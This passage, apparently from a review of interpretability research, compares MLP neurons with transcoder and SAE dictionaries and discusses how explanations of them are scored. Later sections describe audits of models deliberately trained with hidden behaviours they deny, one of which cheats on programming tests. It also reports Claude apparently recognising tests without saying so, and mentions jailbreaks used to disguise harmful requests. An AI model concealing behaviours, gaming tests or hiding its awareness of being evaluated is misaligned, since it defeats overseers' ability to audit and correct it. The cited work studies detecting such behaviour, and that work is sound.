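The neuron circuits leave attention running, so "nearly perfect" refers only to the part of the preference that disappears when the MLP neurons are ablated. Identifying 200 neurons also doesn't show how they work together. When the researchers kept only the important connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

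The neurons are also not always easy to describe. One of the most important for choosing a verb after phrases like "The secretaries near the cars" is strongly positive on the English word "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Both patterns involve singular words, so the neuron makes sense for this task, but an automatic description of its positive side mentions only "it" and "may". The description of another neuron in the same circuit is about the word "Times", which has no obvious connection with subject-verb agreement.

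Arora and colleagues had more success with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 257 important neurons for this question and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Scaling the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, usually as the descriptions suggested. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that some neurons have an interpretable role, but the six groups leave out 234 of the 257 important neurons.

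### Pruned neurons against transcoders

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a few neurons per token could replace an MLP on ordinary text, which a circuit for one task doesn't show. They kept only the neurons with the largest activations on each token, usually between 32 and 128, and compared them with transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

They also treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate units. In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation is $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. When the activation is large in magnitude, $g$ is nearly always positive and $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so $a$ has the same sign as $u$. Strong positive activations therefore occur when the input lies roughly along one direction, and strong negative activations when it lies along another, nearly perpendicular one. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons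 per layer, so splitting them by sign gives 20,480 units, compared with about 262,000 latents in a typical Gemma Scope 2 transcoder.

Without further changes, the pruned neurons in Gemma 3 4B had a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski think the likely cause is that Gemma 3 normalises the MLP's output, which rescales whatever remains after pruning.

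They then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the pruned output. If neuron $i$ adds the direction $d_i$, the corrected output is

$$\hat{y} = b + W\sum_{i \in \text{top } k} a_i\, d_i = b + \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} a_i\,(W d_i)$$

With this correction, the neurons' KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders at similar sparsity in all the models tested. Their FVU was still substantially higher. Adding a linear path from the layer's input lowered the FVU but did not reduce the KL divergence further. According to the main text, this closed some of the gap in FVU, but an appendix reports that neurons with the extra path had a lower FVU than the transcoders.

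The right-hand side of the equation shows that the correction replaces the direction each neuron adds with a learned one. The model's own neurons still determine which units are active and how strongly, so the result is partly a dictionary, with the model's encoder and a trained decoder. The map for a layer of Gemma 3 4B has about 6.6 million trained weights, compared with about 1.3 billion for a transcoder with 262,000 latents.

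A more serious problem is that the researchers trained the map to reduce KL divergence as well as FVU, and they describe no such training for the transcoders. The neurons may have scored better partly because their map was trained on the metric used in the comparison. Training the same kind of map on the transcoders' outputs would show how much of the advantage comes from the neurons themselves. Until someone does this, the result shows that a few neurons per token contain enough information for good predictions, but not that they contain more than the same number of latents.

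### How many latents are copies of neurons?

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder latents closely resemble single neurons. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold (0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test) with those of the same neuron. Neuron features are a minority of most dictionaries but fire more than ten times as often as other latents. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, neuron features make up 6% of the dictionary and 58% of all latent activations in the 1B model, and 37% and 83% in the 27B model.

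The share of activations that neuron features account for is lower in early layers and depends on the dictionary. Under the stricter threshold, neuron features account for 64% of activations in a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, but only 13% to 25% in the TopK transcoders that the researchers trained themselves.

To test which latents reflect the layer's computation, they compared Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. For a transcoder, it is

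$$J = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

where $e_i$ is latent $i$'s encoder direction and $d_i$ its decoder direction. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP's own, with each treated as one long vector. It was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder and about the same for its neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other latents together. In late layers, the same number of pruned neurons, with no learned correction, did as well as the full transcoder or better.

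This test favours neurons by design, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron, and pruning keeps some of those terms. It is also a first-order test, so it measures only responses to very small changes in the input. Suppose four neurons with perpendicular input and output directions always receive equal inputs on real text. One latent that merges them could reproduce their joint output exactly, but its Jacobian alignment with the four would be only 0.5, because it would respond differently to a change in one neuron's input alone. A latent with low alignment therefore does not copy the layer's internal mechanism, but it may still predict the layer's output on ordinary text.

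Retraining gives more evidence that the neuron features are not arbitrary. The researchers trained pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted latents with a close match in the other run:

| Width | Latents found in both runs | Neuron features | Latents that are both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
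| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

The share of recurring latents that were neuron features fell from about 78% at the smallest width to 48% at the largest. Making the dictionary about 30 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring latents, to near the number of sign-split neurons in the layer. In TopK transcoders, the other latents tended to stay close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48.

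The claim that transcoders reliably learn little besides neurons applies to Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK designs, not to transcoders in general. JumpReLU transcoders are an exception. At a width of 262,000, one JumpReLU design had about 67,000 recurring latents but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four fifths of its recurring latents were something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these latents are.

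In an arithmetic experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, setting 28 neurons in layer 18 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 23.6%. The researchers found 87 latents in a transcoder that write to the same part of the layer's output, and removing all of them cut accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely match neurons cut accuracy to 75.2%, while removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

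The gap between 75.2% and 30.6% suggests that those 24 latents can partly make up for the other 63 when those are removed. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of training, but if they did nothing, removing the 63 should do as much damage as removing all 87. On this task the neurons are clearly the more compact description, since 28 of them matter slightly more than 87 latents.

### Where the dictionaries do better

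Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how easy it is to tell units apart. In each trial, a language model was given ten text excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and had to assign one more excerpt to the right unit. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. A neuron's strongest activations often share a clear theme that its weaker ones lack, so a description of the strongest ones covers less of the neuron's activity.

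The difference is much larger for narrow concepts. The researchers collected 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the transcoder latent and the neuron that best detected each pair. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activates each unit contains the pair. It did for 75.6% of the pairs with latents and for none with neurons.

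No single neuron isolates a pair, but a classifier that combined eight neurons detected the pairs with an average AUROC above 0.98 in each of those layers, so the information is still present in the neurons.

The advantage of latents over neurons also varies between dictionaries. In Qwen3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder, 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 0.6% for neurons. Neurons did better on broader concepts. Across 113 classification tasks, including sentiment and toxicity, the best single neuron's average AUROC was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than the best single latent's in all eight models tested. However, the neurons' results on word pairs show that a unit can score well on a classification task without representing the concept.

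Latents can also combine neurons in useful ways. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 fire. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colours in general, and a third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One TopK transcoder had latents whose strongest activations were all on "red". One of these latents had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.73 to the first neuron's direction and 0.85 to a weighted sum of four neurons. Dictionaries are supposed to provide this kind of separation, though this is a single case.

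In attribution graphs, the comparison also depends on the dictionary's design. On 30 prompts, with between 10 and 100 units active per token, Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons, meaning that more of the paths from input to output avoided error nodes. TopK transcoders did not score higher than the pruned neurons. Pruned neurons can therefore do better on KL divergence and still leave more of an individual computation unexplained.

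### Reconstruction as a guide to behaviour

Most of these results come from a handful of tasks and from base models, which have not been further trained to act as chat assistants. The subject–verb agreement task uses short, templated sentences and a choice between two words, but neurons could do worse on behaviour that draws on many rare facts. The transcoder comparisons use mostly English text and models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Many of the largest open models now use mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many small MLPs, and the evidence on those layers is preliminary.

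Within these limits, the corrected neurons show that a replacement with a larger reconstruction error can do less harm to the model's predictions, as also happens with end-to-end dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the transcoders may be reconstructing variance that the model hardly uses, which is probably true of some of what transcoders learn. But training the correction on KL divergence favours errors that do little harm to the predictions, so the result doesn't tell us how much of the transcoders' extra variance is useless.

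Better evidence comes from transcoders that the researchers trained without a KL term, all for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

| Transcoder | Active latents per token | FVU | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32 | 0.195 | 1.29 |
| Encoder started from neuron directions | 32 | 0.209 | 1.16 |
| Latents fire only when an assigned neuron is active | 32 | 0.221 | 1.15 |
| Directions pushed towards sums of a few neurons | 32 | 0.213 | 1.38 |
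| Standard | 64 | 0.166 | 0.77 |

Among the four dictionaries with 32 active latents, the one with the highest FVU has the lowest KL divergence. The differences are small enough that some could be noise, but doubling the number of active latents in the standard design improved both measures substantially.

FVU seems to be a reasonable guide for comparing sparsity levels within one design, but a poor one for comparing different designs or comparing latents with neurons. A dictionary with a lower FVU than a set of neurons may still account for less of the model's behaviour, and only a test of that behaviour can show whether it does.

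## Can interpretability and coverage be combined in one measure?

A set of units can pass a test of behaviour even if nobody understands any of them. We can test understanding and coverage together by using the descriptions of latents to predict when they fire, then running the model with those predictions in place of the real activations. If the descriptions are accurate, the model's output should stay roughly the same.

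In 2023, OpenAI tested descriptions of single neurons by replacing a neuron's activations with those predicted from its description and comparing the model's outputs before and after. OpenAI called this test ablation scoring, and Atkinson and Feucht regard it as the gold standard for judging a description. Scores for separate neurons don't give a total for the model, because the errors in thousands of descriptions could add up or cancel out.

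### Replacing every latent with its explanation

Gao and colleagues extended the idea to a whole dictionary. Their measure, explanation reconstruction, is the loss of a model that has to work from the explanations alone at one layer. The calculation has five steps:

1. Write an explanation of each latent.
2. Use the explanation to predict the latent's activation, $s_i$, on every token of some text.
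3. Multiply the predictions by a factor $c_i$ that puts them on the right scale.
4. Decode the rescaled predictions with the dictionary's own directions:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i c_i\, s_i\, d_i$$

5. Insert this vector into the model in place of the original activation and measure the prediction loss.

The vector leaves out the reconstruction error, so the loss reflects both what the dictionary misses and what the explanations get wrong.

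The third step is necessary because an explanation may predict where a latent fires but not how strongly. If $a$ is the true activation, the best factor minimises the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}[(a - cs)^2] = \mathbb{E}[a^2] - 2c\,\mathbb{E}[sa] + c^2\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]$$

which happens at $c = \mathbb{E}[sa]/\mathbb{E}[s^2]$.

Suppose a latent's activations on four tokens are 0, 2, 0 and 4, and its explanation predicts 0, 1, 1 and 1. Then $\mathbb{E}[sa]$ is 6/4 and $\mathbb{E}[s^2]$ is 3/4, so the scaling factor is 2 and the rescaled predictions are 0, 2, 2 and 2. The false alarm on the third token and the underestimate on the fourth each add 4 to the squared error, for a total of 8. The squared activations sum to 20, so the explanation accounts for 1 − 8/20 = 60% of that total.

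In general, the explained share is $\mathbb{E}[sa]^2 / (\mathbb{E}[s^2]\,\mathbb{E}[a^2])$. If the activations and predictions are all 0 or 1, this equals precision times recall, so an overly broad description gets a low share. In the earlier example of a latent for "don't stop" and "won't stop", the description "the word 'stop'" scored 0.95 on a small detection test. If only one "stop" in ten activates the latent, that description has a precision of 0.1 and explains 10% of the squared activation.

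Writing and testing explanations with GPT-4 would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues explained latents with token patterns instead of sentences. Their method takes up to 16 random examples that activate a latent and cuts each example down to the shortest ending that still activates the latent at least half as strongly. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with padding. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard.

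In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, these patterns explained more of the model than bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens) did. Wider dictionaries gave a lower loss, and so did sparser ones. Sparsity has the opposite effect with real activations, where more active latents reconstruct better. The difference is probably because token patterns fit sparse latents more closely, which outweighs the larger reconstruction error. The combined measure can therefore favour a different dictionary from the one with the best coverage.

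Explaining more than bigrams is an easy standard to meet, though, and token patterns are a poor way to express explanations. For one latent, the pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, but for another, 0.06 and 0.05. A person could describe a latent for medicine in one word, but no short token pattern matches every passage about medicine. The measure may therefore count a latent as unexplained only because its concept is too abstract for a token pattern.

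### Replacing latents with sentences

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran a similar test with explanations in English. They trained a transcoder for the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents and 32 active per token, and generated a one-sentence explanation of each latent. Llama 3 8B was given each explanation with a passage and predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly the latent should fire on the last token. This took about 327 million predictions for 10,000 passages.

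Llama predicted far too much activity. The researchers corrected for this with quantile normalisation, which keeps the order of a latent's predictions but changes their values to match the distribution of the latent's real activations. If a latent fires on one token in a thousand, only the highest thousandth of its predictions stay above zero.

Even so, using the rewritten layer raised the loss about as much as setting the layer's output to zero. Using the transcoder with its real activations already raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on about 25% of the data. Predicting every activation from a sentence raised it to that of a checkpoint trained on 10% to 15%. Without quantile normalisation, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. An SAE for the residual stream gave similar results.

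Rewriting only part of the transcoder did not solve the problem. When the researchers replaced the latents with the highest detection scores first, the loss was only slightly lower than when they set the same share of latents to zero, and replacing randomly chosen latents gave a higher loss than zeroing.

The main cause was false alarms. The explanations had a specificity of about 80%, meaning that Llama correctly predicted about 80% of inactive latents to be inactive. With 32,768 latents, that gives about 6,500 false alarms per token, compared with 32 active latents. Even 99% specificity would give about 330 false alarms. Quantile normalisation removed many false alarms but also many correct predictions.

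Explanations with higher detection scores had higher specificity and sensitivity, so the scores are informative. But a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples makes important differences in specificity look small. If two explanations have perfect sensitivity but specificities of 99% and 99.9%, they score 0.995 and 0.9995, although the first produces ten times as many false alarms.

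The loss also depends on the length of the explanation, the calibration and the model that reads it, so the poor result doesn't show that the latents are uninterpretable. Llama 3 8B, the model used here, is weak by current standards. With a better estimate of the distributions for quantile normalisation, the rewritten model did better than one that used zeroes instead. Paulo and Belrose expect that calibrating on 100,000 passages would help, but the cost kept them from checking.

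The same procedure would work for neurons. A full set of neurons leaves no reconstruction error, so all the damage would come from the descriptions. But neurons are active on many more tokens, so the descriptions would have to predict how strongly each one fires, not just whether it does.

### When the explanations are trained on the score

Natural language autoencoders, a more recent method, use text instead of latents. One language model describes an activation in fewer than 500 tokens, and a second rebuilds the activation from that text. Both learn by reducing the reconstruction error. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that the text alone accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in activations from three Claude models.

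This is appealing as a combined measure because everything in the reconstruction has passed through words, but the training objective doesn't require those words to be readable or true. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on ordinary summaries and then penalising the writer for drifting from that style. The finished descriptions still contain false details. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions.

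Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. A false sentence would allow an equally good reconstruction as a true one if the second model had learned which activation that sentence goes with.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some separate evidence that the descriptions are meaningful. When Claude was writing a couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. Claude then ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time.

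Šekrst and Geld's objection applies much less to the test by Paulo and Belrose, because neither the explainer nor the reader was trained to reduce the reconstruction error. If they had been, a low error could just mean that they had developed a private code.

An explanation can also score well by being very long. One that listed every passage on which a latent fires would predict that latent perfectly on those passages, but we would learn nothing from it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures conciseness by the number of bits needed to describe the latents on a given input. Specifying which 32 of 32,768 latents are active takes about 360 bits, not counting their strengths, and doubling the width adds 32 more. Counting bits therefore penalizes a wide dictionary for having more latents to choose from, which squared error does not.

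### Plotting the score against the loss

We can't tell from a single combined number whether a bad result comes from the units or their descriptions. We can instead keep the two measurements separate and plot each dictionary as a point, with its average explanation score on one axis and the rise in loss on the other. Varying L0 for a given design produces a curve. One design is clearly better than another if it has a higher score at every level of loss.

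Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared SAEs for MLP outputs with ordinary transcoders and skip transcoders. A skip transcoder adds a linear path from the layer's input to its output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

For each dictionary, they scored about 500 latents, drawing the active examples evenly from ten levels of activation. The table gives their results in the order SAE / transcoder / skip transcoder, with a dash where they did not train an ordinary transcoder:

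| Model | Width | L0 | Fuzzing | Detection | Rise in loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | 0.746 / 0.854 / 0.864 | 0.702 / 0.787 / 0.809 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.718 / 0.837 / 0.869 | 0.672 / 0.775 / 0.811 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.784 / – / 0.895 | 0.727 / – / 0.838 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 0.772 / – / 0.857 | 0.717 / – / 0.794 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
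| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 0.805 / – / 0.846 | 0.758 / – / 0.796 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

The skip transcoders beat the SAEs on both axes in all five settings. The ordinary transcoders scored higher than the SAEs but also damaged the predictions more, so the choice between those two depends on which matters more to us.

The Pythia 160M rows also show why each design needs to be measured at more than one L0. Doubling the SAE's L0 reduced the rise in loss from 1.10% to 0.79% but lowered its fuzzing score from 0.746 to 0.718. Someone who compared two designs at different L0 values could mistake this tradeoff for a difference between the designs. The ordinary transcoder's loss got worse when its L0 doubled, which is unusual and may reflect a poor training run.

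The skip transcoder's lead in coverage comes from its linear path, which nobody has explained and which has no latents to describe or score. On Pythia 160M, adding the path cut the rise in loss substantially but raised the scores only slightly, so the better scores come mostly from predicting the layer's output from its input. A fixed linear map may be easier to study than an error vector that changes with every token, but Paulo and colleagues leave that analysis to future work.

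We can put neurons on the same kind of plot by varying how many of them we keep. In the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, the SAE would beat the top ten neurons on both axes, though only narrowly on the explanation score. It would beat the full set of neurons only on the explanation score.

### Better reconstruction without better scores

Reconstruction and explanation scores do not always rise together, so one axis is not enough. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) gives an example, using three dictionaries with 16,896 latents trained on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. One was an ordinary SAE, and one had an encoder with an additional hidden layer. The third had no encoder and used the locally competitive algorithm (LCA) to search for a sparse solution separately for each input.

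| Method | Normalised error | L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | about 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The additional layer reduced the error by only 10% but greatly improved the explanation score. LCA had 15% more error than the ordinary SAE and about the same score. Some of LCA's extra error could be due to its lower L0, and O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised its training.

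The explanations in this study came only from each latent's ten strongest activations. The researchers acknowledge that this could miss what a latent does when it activates more weakly, so the lead of 0.23 might be smaller over the whole range. They also could not explain why the more complex encoder scored so well. One long-standing worry is that a powerful encoder could compute features the model itself doesn't use, and neither axis of the plot would show this.

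### How much should each unit count?

An average explanation score also depends on how we weight the units, and they are usually weighted equally. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), for example, scores each latent once and takes a plain mean over up to 100 latents in each group. It leaves out latents that never fire outside their strongest examples, giving them no weight, because the test also needs other examples.

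Weighting by frequency can change the result considerably. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. Almost none of the latents in a frequently active band were clearly interpretable, but 61 of 141 latents sampled from a less active band did significantly better than chance. A plain mean over such a dictionary would be higher than one weighted by frequency.

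A weight based on activation should also account for the length of the unit's direction, because doubling a unit's activation $f_i$ and halving its direction vector $d_i$ leaves its contribution unchanged. A better weight is the average squared length of the vector the unit adds, $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_i d_i\rVert^2$, which also puts neurons and latents on the same scale.

We could instead weight each unit by how much the model's output changes when we remove it. Suppose there are two latents. One scores 0.9, carries 5% of the squared activation and accounts for 60% of the effect on the output. The other scores 0.6, carries 95% of the squared activation and accounts for 40% of the effect. The plain mean is 0.75, the activation-weighted mean is about 0.62, and the effect-weighted mean is 0.78.

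| Weight | What it rewards | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Many units that are easy to describe, however rare | A few frequent units that nobody understands |
| Squared contribution | Clear descriptions of the units that carry most of the activation | Small contributions with a large effect on the output |
| Effect of removing the unit | Clear descriptions of the units that predictions depend on | Units that can stand in for one another |

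If either of two latents is enough to produce an answer, removing only one doesn't change the answer, so both get a weight of zero. The addition experiment in Llama 3.1 8B seems to include a case like this, since 24 of the latents mattered only after the researchers removed the other 63.

Explanation reconstruction avoids this by replacing all the units at once. A badly described unit then raises the loss to the extent that the model depends on it, and nobody has to choose the weights. But we can't tell from the total which descriptions to improve.

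### What a fair report would contain

Karvonen and colleagues argue that no single ideal measure exists and recommend reporting several. For a comparison of neurons with latents, a fair report would include at least the following:

- Results at the same L0 for both, preferably at several values. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering the range from 20 to 200, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity. The report should also give the number of units that someone would have to read about.
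- Explanation scores over the full range of activations, using the same texts and judge for both. The test needs enough inactive text to measure the rate of false alarms, and the report should say how it weights the units.
- The model's loss with the units inserted, next to the losses of the intact model and the model with zeroed activations. Ideally, researchers would measure this once with real activations and once with activations predicted from the descriptions. The first result shows the damage from what the units miss, and the further rise in the second shows the damage from the descriptions.
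- A statement that everything outside the described units counts as unexplained. For a dictionary, this includes the reconstruction error and any linear path. For neurons, it includes the activity of those left out to match the dictionary's L0, so a pruned set of neurons has an error too.

How a measure treats reconstruction error can determine its result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts dictionaries after all 26 layers of a Gemma model and adds the error back as a fixed vector, so the output would match the original even if the dictionaries reconstructed nothing.

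## When is a clean but partial dictionary good enough?

Many uses of a dictionary don't require an account of the whole model. If one latent shows why a classifier is failing, it makes no difference that the dictionary lacks a million others. On this view, low coverage is a problem only if the missing part contains something we need, and that depends on the use:

| Use | What the dictionary has to cover | What a gap costs |
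|---|---|---|
| Finding hypotheses | Something worth checking | A missed lead |
| Detecting or steering a known concept | That concept, in every situation that matters | Missed cases, or steering that fails |
| Claiming that a concept is absent | Nearly every concept of that kind | A false conclusion |

### Finding hypotheses

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that dictionaries are best suited to finding things nobody thought to look for. They point out that the main negative results concern concepts researchers chose in advance, while the successes come from open questions, such as what makes people click on a headline. In an earlier study led by Movva, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines and selected the latents that best predicted engagement. A language model then described each selected latent, producing hypotheses of the form "headlines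 about X get more clicks".

We can test such a hypothesis by labeling the headlines for X directly, without using the latent. A latent that misses half the cases of its concept can still suggest the right hypothesis, and a misleading one only leads us to run an unnecessary test. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model. However, these findings are about headlines, not the inner workings of a model.

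Latents have also exposed faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues were training classifiers to recognise harmful requests when they noticed that one of the most useful latents responded to question marks. Only their harmless examples contained questions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A latent for full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, and counting the final characters confirmed that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often.

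In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent fired on many sentences that looked ungrammatical but were labeled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label in 25% of cases. The latents had revealed real faults, but an ordinary linear classifier on the raw activations also revealed both. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear classifiers alone, though they accept that other methods might have worked.

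For audits of language models, the best evidence comes from *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would usually not admit to. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each version and made ten guesses about the behaviour. It did this 16 times with each set of tools. The SAE tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and listed the most active latents wherever they shared a theme.

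One version was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this bias in one of 16 runs with ordinary prompting, and in eight with the SAE. The dictionary's latents for AI governance and criticism of government gave the agent a lead, which it confirmed by asking the model about AI policy.

The researchers picked out this case, and the SAE provided little benefit overall. Even in this case, other tools did better. A language model trained to answer questions about activations led to 14 successes, and two tools that automatically wrote varied prompts led to 15 each. The agent also sometimes failed for reasons other than low coverage. In a version that cheated on programming tests, the SAE listed latents for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

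Partial methods have also helped researchers study a commercial model. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases where the model appeared to recognise a test without saying so, and corroborated these findings with independent methods. These autoencoders differ from sparse dictionaries, but their coverage is also partial. Anthropic also tried using SAE latents in the same model's alignment assessment.

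### Detecting or steering a known concept

We can steer a model towards a concept by adding the direction of one latent to the model's activations as it generates text. This needs no other latents, so a partial dictionary could be enough. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests whether dictionaries with better explanation scores are also better for steering. The study used 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0.

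The explanation and steering scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$) of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 65% of pairs of dictionaries, the one with the better explanation score also steers better. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and was not distinguishable from zero at an L0 of 320 or more.

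The researchers then selected latents by their effect on the model's output. They amplified each latent and measured

$$\Delta C = \ln\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{after}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the most likely next token. They ranked the latents by the size of this change, tried several groups and kept the best group for each dictionary. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, and it roughly doubled in the other two models. Some of this gain may come from keeping the best of several groups.

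After selection, the correlation with the explanation score fell to 0.08, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.26). The confidence intervals before and after selection overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But if we can test the effects of latents directly, the average explanation score seems to be little help in choosing a dictionary.

This study doesn't test coverage, because the concepts for each dictionary came from descriptions of its own latents. Lacking a latent for deception, for example, would not lower a dictionary's score. Kantamneni and colleagues tested coverage better by starting with 113 classification datasets and checking whether dictionaries could detect the concept each one required. The tasks included recognising basketball players, happy tweets and front-page headlines.

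For each of 113 tasks, the researchers trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents in a Gemma 2 9B sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary that differed most between the two classes. They compared these classifiers with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. To mimic how someone would choose a method in practice, they picked the one that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on separate test data. When the SAE classifiers were among the options, they were chosen on 14 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly.

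Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to help more under difficult conditions, because a classifier limited to meaningful concepts might avoid learning accidental patterns. The SAE classifiers did not improve results on average when training examples were few or classes were unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

An apparent advantage in another test also shrank. When the SAE classifiers could use latents from every token instead of just the last one, they beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. When the baselines could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

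A latent with a good description can still miss its concept in some text. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations this fell to 0.64, because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. Absorption can cause similar gaps within one language. A detector has to cover its concept in all the text it will be used on, and a test on familiar text can't establish that.

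Other latents were misleading in different ways. One identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUROC of 0.78, but its description was "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations", so it probably relied on an accidental pattern. Another identified Italian examples almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.989, but had a bad description, which mentioned the names of researchers and scientific authors.

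Better reconstruction did not reliably produce better detectors. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs and found a slight but not statistically significant improvement in newer ones. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks.

### Did the DeepMind tests show a fault in dictionaries?

Smith and colleagues tested whether classifiers could detect that a user intends harm, which matters for safety. They trained the classifiers on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with jailbreaks (instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards), and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 on the new requests. No single dictionary latent could fit even the training data. A combination of about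 20 latents could, but it transferred less well to the new requests than the linear probe did. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

Because of this and other negative results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They still considered dictionaries useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

In the discussion of the post, Sam Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that the experiment was more a test of interpretability in general than of dictionaries. He argued that even if a dictionary split activations into understandable concepts with nothing missing, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not perform better on new data. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a gap this large suggested the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts. The team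 also based its decision on missing features, absorption and the shortage of convincing successes elsewhere.

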